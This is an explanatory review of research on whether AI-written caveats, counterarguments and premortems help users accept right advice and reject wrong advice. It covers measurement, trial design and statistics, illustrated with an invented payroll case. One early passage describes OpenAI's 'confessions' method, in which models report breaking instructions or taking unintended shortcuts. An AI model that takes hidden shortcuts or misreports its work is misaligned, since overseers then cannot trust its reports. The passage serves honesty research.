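# Do AI-written caveats, premortems and counterarguments improve users' decisions?

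## What model-written failure analyses are and what they are meant to do

A model-written failure analysis is text in which an AI language model explains how its own answer could be wrong or its plan could fail. It can be a line at the foot of a chat window or a page of objections under a recommendation. Some developers require it in their rules for model behaviour, and users can ask for it in a prompt. The reader usually has to decide whether to follow the model's advice, and the practical question is whether the analysis improves that decision.

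Take an invented case. The owner of a firm with forty employees asks an AI assistant about payroll. The assistant recommends moving to a new supplier next month, because the new service costs a third less and connects to the firm's accounting software. Any of the following could accompany that advice:

- A generic caveat: "AI can make mistakes. Check important information."
- A specific caveat: "The saving depends on leaving your present contract at thirty days' notice. You did not attach the contract, so check that clause first."
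- A counterargument section: "There are reasons to stay. Your present supplier already handles your night-shift allowances, and a move in the middle of the tax year means carrying over every employee's year-to-date figures."
- A premortem: "It is three months from now and the move has failed. The year-to-date figures did not transfer, eleven people received the wrong pay, and the old supplier had already closed your account."

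A caveat is a short statement that an answer may be wrong, incomplete or uncertain. It can be generic enough to fit any answer, or specific to the advice it accompanies. A specific caveat identifies the assumption most likely to make that advice fail.

A counterargument section gives reasons against the model's own recommendation, but it need not identify an error. Even if every fact in the payroll advice were correct, there would still be reasons to make no change, so a good recommendation can include such a section as easily as a bad one.

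In a premortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. Ruettimann's *How to Run a Premortem* credits the psychologist Gary Klein with developing the exercise for people about to commit to a plan. In the payroll case, the model writes the explanation and the owner only reads it.

Developers have begun to train models to write longer reports of this kind. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for getting a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. According to VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI*, the model writes the report after its main answer, listing the instructions that applied, grading how well it met them and noting any uncertainties or judgment calls. OpenAI wants these reports partly for monitoring and training, so the reader may well be a developer rather than the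 person taking the advice.

### What the user does with the advice

Reliance means acting on the AI's advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as behaviour and distinguishes it from trust, a state of mind. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. If the owner signs with the new supplier on the assistant's recommendation, they have relied on the assistant, regardless of how much they would say they trust it.

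Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. If the present contract requires six months' notice and leaving early would wipe out the saving, signing is overreliance. If the move is sound but the premortem frightens the owner out of it, the warning has caused underreliance.

Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who follow an accurate system on everything can do well while merely complying, so a good overall result doesn't prove appropriate reliance. One way to do better is to verify the advice, which means checking it against a source other than the AI's own statement. The owner would check it against the contract.

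### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which the company describes as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), is unusually explicit about the purpose of caveats. Its rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does, and should do so more plainly as the doubt and the stakes rise. The warning about the notice clause easily passes that test because it tells the owner which page to read before signing, whereas "AI can make mistakes" doesn't point the owner to any particular action.

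Under the same rules, a confident right answer ranks first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Hedging makes wrong answers less bad but right answers less good, so it helps only if it falls mainly on the wrong ones. A warning is diagnostic if it appears more often, or more strongly, when the answer is wrong.

The rules also reject vague hedging. If a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the model should give the likely reasons and add that there is no official confirmation. OpenAI marks it as a violation if the model replies that it's hard to say and all speculation.

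### Two expectations

People who favour failure analyses expect them to work by informing the reader or by making the reader think. The owner may not know that the saving depends on a notice period, and a sentence about it would tell them. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, compare the ideal model to a doctor, whom patients don't expect to know everything but do trust to separate diagnoses from hypotheses. They concede that a model may be unable to tell when it is wrong, but its wording could still reflect how likely it is to give the same answer if asked again.

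The accuracy of the text matters less if it works by making the reader think. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) argues for AI as a "provocateur" that critiques a person's work, and it accepts that the provocations can be wrong. For example, an owner may remember the night-shift allowances while dismissing a mistaken objection about tax figures.

Sceptics expect ritual hedging, meaning routine warnings that don't help readers tell right advice from wrong. Readers may ignore these warnings, especially after seeing the same one many times, or they may become warier of all advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of the evidence, describes an experiment by Bo and colleagues that tested three interventions, including a standing disclaimer, with 400 participants. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings,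 but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

The text could also raise trust by sounding candid. An adviser who volunteers a weakness seems honest, and the reader may then stop looking for other weaknesses. This effect is plausible but almost untested. Blanchard and colleagues cite consumer research in which thinking about a persuader's tactics could make the persuader more credible, if the tactics themselves seemed credible. They add that nobody has studied whether users respond the same way to an AI adviser's disclaimers and uncertainty language.

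These expectations predict different behaviour. If readers ignore the text, they will accept right and wrong advice as often as before. If it makes them generally wary, they will accept both less often, and if its candour disarms them, they will accept both more often. If it works as hoped, they will reject more of the wrong advice and accept right advice as often as before. An experiment that measures only how often people accept wrong advice therefore can't distinguish general wariness from success.

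### From what the model knows to what the user chooses

For a failure analysis to help by informing the reader, five links have to hold in order.

| Link | In the payroll case | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has, or can find, some signal of where it may be wrong | Something marks the missing contract as a weak point | Comparisons of models' confidence with answer keys |
| The answer includes that signal in words | The notice clause appears in the reply | Counts of warnings on right and wrong answers |
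| The user reads and understands it | The owner gets as far as the caveat and grasps it | Experiments on wording, length and repetition |
| The user checks or reconsiders | The owner opens the contract | Records of source-checking; comparisons of reading objections with producing them |
| The user ends with a better choice | The owner moves if the notice is thirty days and waits if it is six months | Experiments with caveats, counterarguments and premortems that score right and wrong advice separately |

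If each of the five links held four times in five, given the ones before it, the text would help about one time in three, because the probabilities multiply (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are invented, and text that works by provoking thought can help even if the first link is weak. Still, a good result at any single link is little evidence of whether the text improves decisions.

Evidence on the first link is mixed and leans negative. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tested 20 frontier models on six benchmarks and found that their confidence largely followed a shared estimate of how hard a question is for language models in general. Claude's self-assessments were as likely to describe Gemini's performance as its own. Such an estimate is somewhat useful because models make more errors on hard questions, but it will not identify a mistake that one model makes and others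 do not.

Training may not close the gap. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on factual questions, and suggest that such training may not teach models to detect their confident errors. Yona and colleagues similarly report that models trained to confess learned to admit intentional violations, but that this ability did not transfer to hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. More encouragingly, the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-5 can describe their own decision processes about as well as people can, an ability that researchers did not find in GPT-4o.

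Writing the payroll caveat takes less self-knowledge than any of this, since anyone reading the conversation can see that the owner never attached the contract. Yet models often fail to mention even visible gaps. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and removed the main thing each one referred to, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models asked for clarification about a third of the time. Of the 471 replies that attempted an answer, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. Across the complete and incomplete questions, the models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, but about three in four wrong answers had no hedge. The researchers had told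 the models to answer concisely, which may have slightly reduced hedging.

Readers may miss a warning even when the reply includes one. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how English, German and Chinese speakers understood a range of model replies to false statements, and most forms of pushback did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate. The models were correcting someone else's claim rather than their own advice, but a caveat in an otherwise favourable recommendation poses much the same problem for a reader. The length of the reply also seems to matter. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants had an estimated 54 percent chance of catching a wrong answer of medium length, compared with 25 percent for a short one and 31 percent for a long one. These estimates are rough because the margins are wide (36 to 71 percent for medium length).

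Researchers more often study whether users rely on a response than whether they check or question it. Blanchard and colleagues classify 18 studies. All of them examine reliance, six examine verification, and two examine skepticism, which the reviewers define as recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking. When reliance falls, it is therefore often unclear whether people checked the answer, thought again or just took a dislike to the AI.

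Extra information about an AI's advice can raise people's scores without helping them judge that advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI adviser that was right on 75 percent of trials. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8 percent when participants saw only the overall advice to 66.9 percent when they also saw explanations and a breakdown of the advice by type of input. The added information led people to follow the AI more often, but they became no better at telling its correct advice from its mistakes. Because the adviser was usually right, following it more often was enough to raise the score. Someone who accepted all the advice without reading it would have scored 75 percent, which is higher than the average of any group.

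### How much of the evidence is direct

Few experiments have tested a complete model-written failure analysis. In the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues classify, researchers mostly varied single features of the advice or the display, such as a disclaimer, a phrase expressing doubt, highlighted words, a source or an explanation. The classification does not list any of these studies as testing a model that argues against its own recommendation or writes a premortem for it.

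*It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a full test. Its 24 participants used an AI tool to shortlist either charities for a grant or films for a family movie night. The tool suggested criteria for ranking the candidates. For half the participants, each suggested criterion came with a "provocation", a model-written critique of no more than two sentences. In the paper's example, a criterion favouring specific proposals came with the provocation that more detail does not guarantee success.

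Participants who saw provocations produced shortlists that were less alike. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the median overlap was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without them for charities, and 0.55 and 0.77 for films. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers found no significant effect on self-reported reflection or trust. The interviews and think-aloud recordings did show people questioning the suggestions. With twelve people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A larger problem is that the tasks had no correct shortlist, so the study could not show whether anyone dropped a bad criterion and kept a good one. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a general problem, because the usual measures of reliance require a known right answer and open-ended advice rarely has one.

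Much of the remaining evidence comes from studies of similar situations. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a model argued against participants' own moral judgments, and people were more likely to change their judgments when they had been less confident and had found the dilemma harder. Gandhi (2021), in the poster *Problems with Premortems*, reports that people who did a premortem themselves became less overconfident but blamed their imagined failures on outside causes such as bad luck. Applying the first result to the payroll advice assumes that the owner responds to an objection to the assistant's view much as they would to an objection to their own. Gandhi's result applies only if reading about an imagined failure has a similar effect to imagining one.

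## How to tell whether a decision improved

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 of them right. A user who sees no warnings accepts 72 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves the right one, so the user ends up with 76 correct decisions. Three rates describe this user:

- Overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers = 16/20 = 80%
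- Underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers = 8/80 = 10%
- Decision accuracy = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) ÷ all answers = (72 + 4)/100 = 76%

Now suppose the developer tries two different warnings on the same 100 answers.

| | No warning | Warning A | Warning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 63 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 16 | 14 | 7 |
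| Agreement (all answers accepted) | 88 | 77 | 77 |
| Overreliance | 80% | 70% | 35% |
| Underreliance | 10% | 21.25% | 12.5% |
| Decision accuracy | 76% | 69% | 83% |

Both warnings reduce agreement from 88 to 77. A researcher who recorded only agreement would rate them equal, although warning A reduces the number of correct decisions by seven and warning B increases it by seven. Warning A has the same effect as telling the user to reject one in eight of the answers they would have accepted, whether right or wrong. Measuring only overreliance would also mislead the researcher, because warning A lowers it by ten points and so would look helpful.

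*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point about an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a user who follows it two-thirds of the time. The user's final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 percent, depending on which answers they reject. In the example above, a user who accepts 77 answers could make anywhere from 57 to 97 correct decisions.

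A little algebra shows when a warning pays. If p is the share of answers that are right, then

decision accuracy = p × (1 − underreliance) + (1 − p) × (1 − overreliance)

If an AI is right 80 percent of the time, overreliance has to fall by more than four points for every point that underreliance rises for decisions to improve overall. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, overreliance has to fall by more than nineteen points. Making users more wary in general is therefore less likely to improve their decisions as models become more accurate.

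Decision accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, though one is usually worse than the other. Warning A prevents two wrong acceptances and causes nine wrong rejections, so it would be worth having if a wrong acceptance were more than four and a half times as bad as a wrong rejection. That might well be true for the payroll owner, because signing too early could mean paying two suppliers for months, while waiting only delays a saving. But warning B does better than A on both kinds of mistake, so it is the better warning however they are weighted.

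The accuracy formula also needs adjusting when a question has more than two possible answers, because someone who rejects a wrong answer can still pick another wrong one.

A fall in trust, like a fall in agreement, doesn't show that decisions improved. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants rated how they related to the AI, including how much they trusted it. Higher ratings correlated weakly with both more accurate decisions (0.26) and more over-reliance (0.22). This suggests that a warning that lowers trust could lead people to reject good advice as easily as bad advice. Satisfaction is also a poor guide. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were happier searching with a language model even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

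### Measures that disagree

Researchers use several tests for over-reliance, and these can conflict. One criterion listed in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) is that people over-rely if they accept a larger share of answers than the system gets right. Another is that they over-rely if they accept wrong answers more often than right ones. The user without a warning over-relies by the first criterion, because they accepted 88 percent of answers from a system that is right 80 percent of the time. They do not over-rely by the second, because they accepted 90 percent of the right answers and 80 percent of the wrong ones. With Warning A, the user would not over-rely by either criterion, but their decisions would be worse than without it.

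*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments and describes the field's constructs as fragmented. Ten of the experiments assess whether people end up accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Another ten consider only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and the remaining two measure whether the technology dominates the person's judgment. Sixteen report decision accuracy and thirteen report overreliance, but only eight report underreliance, the type of error that warning A causes.

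"Overreliance" is calculated in more than one way. Suppose the user who saw no warning had first written down their own answers and got 70 right. Their answers match 60 of the AI's right answers and 10 of its wrong ones. In the other 30 cases they disagree, and the AI is right in 20 and the user in 10. The user then switches to the AI's answer 12 times when it is right and 6 times when it is wrong. The totals are the same as before, with 72 right answers accepted and 16 wrong ones.

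| What counts as overreliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of all wrong answers | 16/20 | 80% |
| Switches to a wrong answer, out of disagreements in which the AI was wrong | 6/10 | 60% |
| Switches to a wrong answer, out of all disagreements | 6/30 | 20% |
| Switches to a wrong answer, out of all questions the user first got right | 6/70 | 9% |

All four rows describe the same decisions. The 20 percent figure uses the formula in the review's appendix. The 9 percent figure uses the formula in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help. In that study, wrong advice misled people in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had first been right. Comparing that 1.7 percent with an 80 percent figure from another experiment would be meaningless. Below, overreliance means the share of all wrong AI answers that people accept.

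Looking only at disagreements helps because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, when a person's first answer already matches the AI's, their final answer doesn't show whether they relied on it. In the example, the user switched to the AI's answer in 60 percent of disagreements, whether the AI was right (12 of 20) or wrong (6 of 10), so they showed no ability to judge the advice itself. They accepted right answers more often than wrong ones overall only because of what they knew beforehand.

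Counting only the cases where the user and the AI disagreed also misses some improvements, such as when a good warning persuades the user to abandon a wrong answer that the AI shared. A trial should report results for both agreements and disagreements.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. The user without a warning is a good example. This user made 76 correct decisions but would have made 80 by accepting every AI answer, which suggests that they followed the AI too little. They also accepted 16 of its 20 wrong answers, which suggests that they followed it too much.

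Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Suppose the question and the advice contain enough information to settle every disagreement. A perfect judge would follow the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements and make 90 correct decisions. The user followed it in 18. Someone who also followed it in 18, but only where it was right, would make 88 correct decisions. Of the 14 correct decisions the user missed, 2 come from following the AI too seldom and 12 from failing to tell its good advice from its bad. A failure analysis that works by informing people should reduce those 12 errors.

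### Doubting, checking and acting

These measures all start from the final decision, so they can't show how a person reached it. Blanchard and colleagues divide the path into three constructs:

- Skepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking.
- Verification is checking it against one or more other sources. People can attempt this without succeeding.
- Reliance is whether the response affects the decision.

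The payroll owner might read the caveat about the notice clause and suspect that the advice is wrong, which is skepticism. Opening the contract to check would be attempted verification, and finding the six-month clause would be successful verification. Signing with the new supplier would be reliance. The owner could stop at any of these steps. They might doubt the advice but sign anyway because they are busy, or reject it out of general unease without opening the contract.

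Researchers usually try to make people doubt or check the advice, but most record only whether people follow it, so their results don't show why a warning works. Developers should put the source one click away if a warning works by making people check more, but the link may add nothing if the warning works by making people uneasy. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that citing sources makes people more willing to attempt a check and that describing where a system tends to fail helps them find the error, but no study has tested whether the two differ in this way.

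Researchers can ask participants how likely the answer is to be wrong, log whether they open a source, and record whether they found the error and what they finally chose. Asking about doubt may create it, so it makes sense to ask only a random half of participants that question. Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend tracking clicks on sources and follow-up questions. They note that heavy reliance with little checking may be a sign of overreliance even when the usual scores look fine.

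### Empty explanations

A text can change behaviour without giving people any information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) summarises a well-known psychology experiment from the 1970s, in which a researcher asked 120 people at a library copier for permission to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed to a request with no reason, 94 percent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 percent agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies". An explanation like the last one, which has the form of a reason but no content, is called placebic.

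Eiband and colleagues tried the same idea with a mock nutrition app. Thirty participants planned meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones (for example, that the app needed certain details because the algorithm required them), and ten saw real ones. Four people in each group that saw explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without them did. Trust ratings were also similar for placebic and real explanations. With only ten people per group, the difference between four and none could easily be chance, and all the participants had a background in IT. The researchers' recommendation to compare real explanations with placebic ones, as well as with none, is more useful than the result.

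Empty text can make people less compliant rather than more. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants saw "bogus" explanations of the AI's predictions, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had made those predictions. Fewer of these participants followed the AI. A trial therefore has to measure, rather than assume, which way an empty failure analysis would push people.

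*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a larger experiment, in which 189 people practised choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. After each practice question, a third saw only the correct answer, a third saw the answer with a placebic explanation, and a third saw it with a useful explanation. Everyone then took a test without help. People who had seen useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had seen placebic ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the explanations, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference. The experiment measured what people learned rather than whether they accepted advice, so it supports using a placebo group more than it supports any prediction about warnings.

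*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a placebic control with language models in place of human readers. The models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, with or without a written explanation. The explanations made the models more confident but no more accurate, and the control showed that the added confidence came from the presence of text rather than its content. People may not respond the same way.

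FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* reports that people did better because they believed an AI was assisting them. A trial of warnings should therefore give every group the same description of the AI, so that differences in expectations aren't mistaken for effects of the warnings.

### A trial that separates information from ritual

A trial could randomly assign people to four groups. All groups would get the same questions and AI answers, and only the text after each answer would differ.

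| Group | Text after the payroll advice |
|---|---|
| No warning | None |
| Generic caveat | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." |
| Real failure analysis | The model's own warning about the missing contract and its notice clause |
| Placebo | A warning of the same length that the model wrote for another firm, about whether the new service can handle staff tips |

The difference between the placebo group and the group without a warning is the effect of having any warning-like text, including any general wariness, any trust that comes from apparent candour and any benefit of slowing down. The difference between the real failure analysis and the placebo is the effect of the content. The placebo and the real analysis should be the same length because *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* found that the length of a response alone can change how many errors people catch.

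If failure analyses are ritual hedging, decision accuracy should be about the same with the real text, the placebo or no text. If they inform people, the real text should improve accuracy more than the placebo does. The real text and the placebo might also help equally, which would suggest that any objection makes people think and that a developer could get the same benefit from a stock list of questions.

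Researchers should pick the placebo at random from analyses of similar questions, without regard to whether the present answer is right. Suppose the model writes more alarming analyses for its wrong answers. If wrong answers were then given placebos from other wrong answers, readers could use the alarming tone as a clue. The questions should be similar because someone reading payroll advice would believe a warning about staff tips, but would take a warning about drug doses as a sign that the AI had broken down.

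A close match can cause the opposite problem. The caveat about a notice period would suit almost any firm that is changing suppliers. If it helped owners just as much when the model had written it for someone else, it would be generic in practice, even if it sounded specific.

When the real text does no better than the placebo, the text may lack useful information, or readers may fail to use it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) distinguishes these cases by comparing an explanation's theoretical value, which is how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from it, with its behavioural value, which is the difference in people's accuracy with and without it. If the theoretical value is close to zero, the text contained almost no useful information for any reader. Researchers can estimate this before recruiting anyone by calculating each warning's likelihood ratio, which is how much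 more likely the warning is to appear on a wrong answer than on a right one.

### Making the trial realistic

Overreliance shows up only when the AI is wrong, so experimenters often include many wrong answers. *Graphionale* (2026) paired 5 of its 15 questions with wrong AI answers, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted errors in 3 of 5 tasks. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), half of the advice on LSAT (US law school admission test) questions was wrong.

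Using a high AI error rate in a study saves money but can change whether a warning appears to help. Suppose a warning cuts the share of wrong AI answers that people accept from 80 to 60 percent, but raises the share of correct answers they reject from 10 to 20 percent. If half of the AI's answers are wrong, the warning raises decision accuracy from 55 to 60 percent. If one in five is wrong, it lowers accuracy from 76 to 72 percent. Participants may also become warier as they see more errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), the researchers predicted before collecting data that people would use an AI less after seeing it make more errors.

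The choice of questions also matters. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. When the AI gave no explanations or sources, participants agreed with 78.2 percent of its wrong answers and 67.2 percent of its right ones. The researchers attributed this to their choice of questions, since the wrong answers probably looked more plausible, and warned against generalising from the result.

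Where possible, studies should use errors the model made without being told to. A model instructed to defend a wrong answer may write a different failure analysis than it would for an ordinary mistake. Graphionale partly addressed this by choosing wrong answers that matched the mix of errors found when testing the model.

Organisations could also run the test at work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes altering AI advice to see whether people notice. It focuses on overreliance but notes that rejecting good advice also needs testing.

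#### Asking for an answer first

In most experiments, including 20 of the 22 in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, participants answer each question before they see the AI's advice. This lets researchers see who changed their minds. Bo and colleagues argue that answering first also gets paid online participants to engage with a problem they would otherwise have no reason to care about.

The drawback of making users answer first is that many people ask an AI so that they don't have to work out the answer themselves. Answering first is also a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice, so it could reduce overreliance before any warning appears. It could also do harm. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) notes that experts who have already put effort into a decision may pay less attention to a recommendation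 that follows. A trial could ask a random half of each group to answer first, then check whether the warning works equally well in both halves.

Researchers could also show the material in stages. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a puzzle, saw the AI's answer and then saw an explanation, and they could revise their own answer after each step. Accuracy improved after the AI's answer and then levelled off, while confidence rose only after the explanation. A trial that showed both together could not have separated those effects. The same method would isolate the effect of a failure analysis, although participants would pay the analysis more attention than they would at the bottom of a long reply.

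#### Stakes, time and repetition

People put more effort into checking when they have something to lose from a mistake. Bo and colleagues paid participants $1.28 plus a bonus of up to $0.26 for correct answers, which averaged $0.07. Much more is at stake in a real decision such as a payroll contract. A trial could raise the bonus and match it to the decision, for instance by deducting more for accepting bad advice than for rejecting good advice. It could also recruit people who make such decisions for a living, since 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used novices.

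Results should include how long decisions take. Bo and colleagues timed each stage and found that participants took significantly longer when they had to work out the AI's answer from its reasoning. If warning B added 30 seconds to each of the 100 answers, users would spend 50 more minutes to get seven more decisions right, or about seven minutes for each. That is worthwhile for a payroll contract but not for choosing a film.

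Finally, the trial should include several sessions, ideally spread over weeks. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* finds that researchers mostly measure one-off interactions and know little about how reliance develops. People may respond less to a warning the more often they see it, so its effect in the last session matters more than in the first.

### How many people it takes

Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall in overreliance from 80 to 70 percent. By convention, they accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when none exists and want an 80 percent chance of finding a real one. In the standard formula for comparing two proportions, these choices correspond to the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84. The average of the two rates is 0.75, so the number of judgments needed in each group is

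n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30)]² ÷ (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 293

The judgments have to be of the AI's wrong answers, so if each participant answers ten questions and the AI gets two wrong, each group needs about 147 people.

That figure is too low because it treats one person's two judgments as independent, and someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept another. The usual correction is to multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of wrong answers each person sees and r is the correlation between that person's judgments of them. With two wrong answers and a correlation of 0.3, chosen here for illustration, each group needs 191 people, or 764 across the four groups.

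Judgments of the same question are also related. If all participants see the same two wrong answers, we learn how people handle those two errors but little about other errors. So the questions should vary between participants, and the analysis should account for some questions being harder than others, as Lukassen and colleagues did by including a separate term for each forecast.

By the same formula, many existing experiments are small. Bo and colleagues recruited about 100 people per group. Each person answered two LSAT questions, and the advice on each question had a 50 percent chance of being wrong. That gives roughly 100 judgments of wrong advice per group, which is enough to detect a fall in overreliance from 80 to about 62 percent, but not a fall from 80 to 70 percent. If a study of this size finds no significant improvement, there could still be a moderate one.

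Measuring a change in underreliance takes an even larger sample. When the AI is right 80 percent of the time, a rise in underreliance from 10 to 12.5 percent cancels the benefit of the ten-point fall in overreliance. Detecting that rise takes about 2,500 judgments of right answers per group, or a little over 310 people answering ten questions each, before any correction for correlation. A trial with 147 people per group could therefore find less overreliance but miss a rise in underreliance large enough to cancel the benefit.

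Comparing the real analysis with the placebo would take even more participants, because the difference is likely to be smaller. If overreliance fell to 70 percent with the placebo and 65 percent with the real analysis, each group would need nearly 1,400 judgments of wrong answers, or about 690 people judging two each.

Studies of better models need still more people. If only one answer in twenty is wrong, a person who answers ten questions sees 0.5 wrong answers on average, and detecting even the ten-point fall from 80 percent takes 586 people per group. Giving each person 100 questions instead would reduce that to about 130, even with a correlation of 0.3. The researchers would have to spread that many questions over several sessions, which would also let them see whether the effect lasts.

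## Checking whether the warning tracks the model's errors

Evaluators can calculate a warning's likelihood ratio by giving the model questions with known answers and counting how often the warning appears when the model is right and when it is wrong.

Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time, and a strong warning appears on 60 percent of its wrong answers and 20 percent of its right ones. Out of 100 answers:

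| | Strong warning | No strong warning | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Share wrong | 43% | 11% | 20% |

The bottom row follows from Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of a warning given an error into the chance of an error given a warning:

P(wrong | warning) = P(warning | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ P(warning) = 0.6 × 0.2 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.43

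The likelihood ratio gives the same result in odds. The warning is three times as likely on a wrong answer as on a right one (60 ÷ 20), so it triples the odds that the answer is wrong, from 1:4 to 3:4, or a 43 percent chance. A missing warning is half as likely on a wrong answer as on a right one (40 ÷ 80), so it halves the odds, from 1:4 to 1:8, or an 11 percent chance.

Now suppose that 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and that the warning appears on 95 percent of the wrong answers and 95 percent of the right ones, a likelihood ratio of 1. Then 19 of the 95 answers with a warning are wrong, as is 1 of the 5 without one. The error rate is 20 percent in both groups, so the warning, even if true, can't help users decide which answers to reject.

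If a developer requires a counterargument section under every recommendation, the section is equally likely to appear whether the recommendation is right or wrong, so its presence has a likelihood ratio of 1. Its content can still be diagnostic, for example if it points to a missing fact more often when the recommendation is wrong. The developer would then need to count the missing facts identified in the sections rather than the sections themselves.

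### What a diagnostic warning is worth

Someone who always follows this AI makes 80 correct decisions in 100. Suppose another user, who would get 60 percent of the questions right alone, follows the AI when there is no warning and uses their own judgment when there is one. They get 64 of the 72 questions without a warning right and about 17 of the 28 with one, or about 81 in total. The warning, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, therefore adds about one correct decision in 100 compared with always following the AI.

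A user who can check the warned answers and gets 90 percent of them right does much better. They get 64 answers right without checking and about 25 more by checking, for a total of about 89.

Both results assume that the user is equally accurate on every question, whether or not the AI warned and whether or not it was right. In practice, questions that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. The AI is right on 16 of its 28 warned answers, or 57 percent, so the first user gains from the warnings only if they are more than 57 percent accurate on those questions. At 50 percent accuracy, they would make 78 correct decisions, two fewer than if they had ignored the warnings.

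With the uninformative warning, the first user would abandon the AI on 95 answers and make 61 correct decisions. The user who checks would still reach about 89, but only by checking 95 answers instead of 28. If they checked 28 answers picked at random, they would reach 83. So a diagnostic warning helps mainly by directing a limited amount of checking to the answers more likely to be wrong, and this benefit depends on the checks being easy enough for people to do.

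### How well models' hedges track their errors

Sadi and colleagues found that five open-weight models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 percent.

The questions were hard for these models, which got about 44 percent of their attempted answers wrong. If a model that is right 80 percent of the time hedged as well as these models did, its hedged answers would be wrong about 36 percent of the time and its unhedged answers about 17 percent. Because 64 percent of the hedged answers would still be right, a user who is 60 percent accurate alone would do better to accept them than to rely on their own judgment. A user who checked the hedged answers with 90 percent accuracy would end up with 84 right answers in 100, up from 80.

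Another common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer carries a stronger warning than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means the warning does no better than guessing. The warning in the invented example scores 0.70, and the wording that Sadi and colleagues coded scored 0.56.

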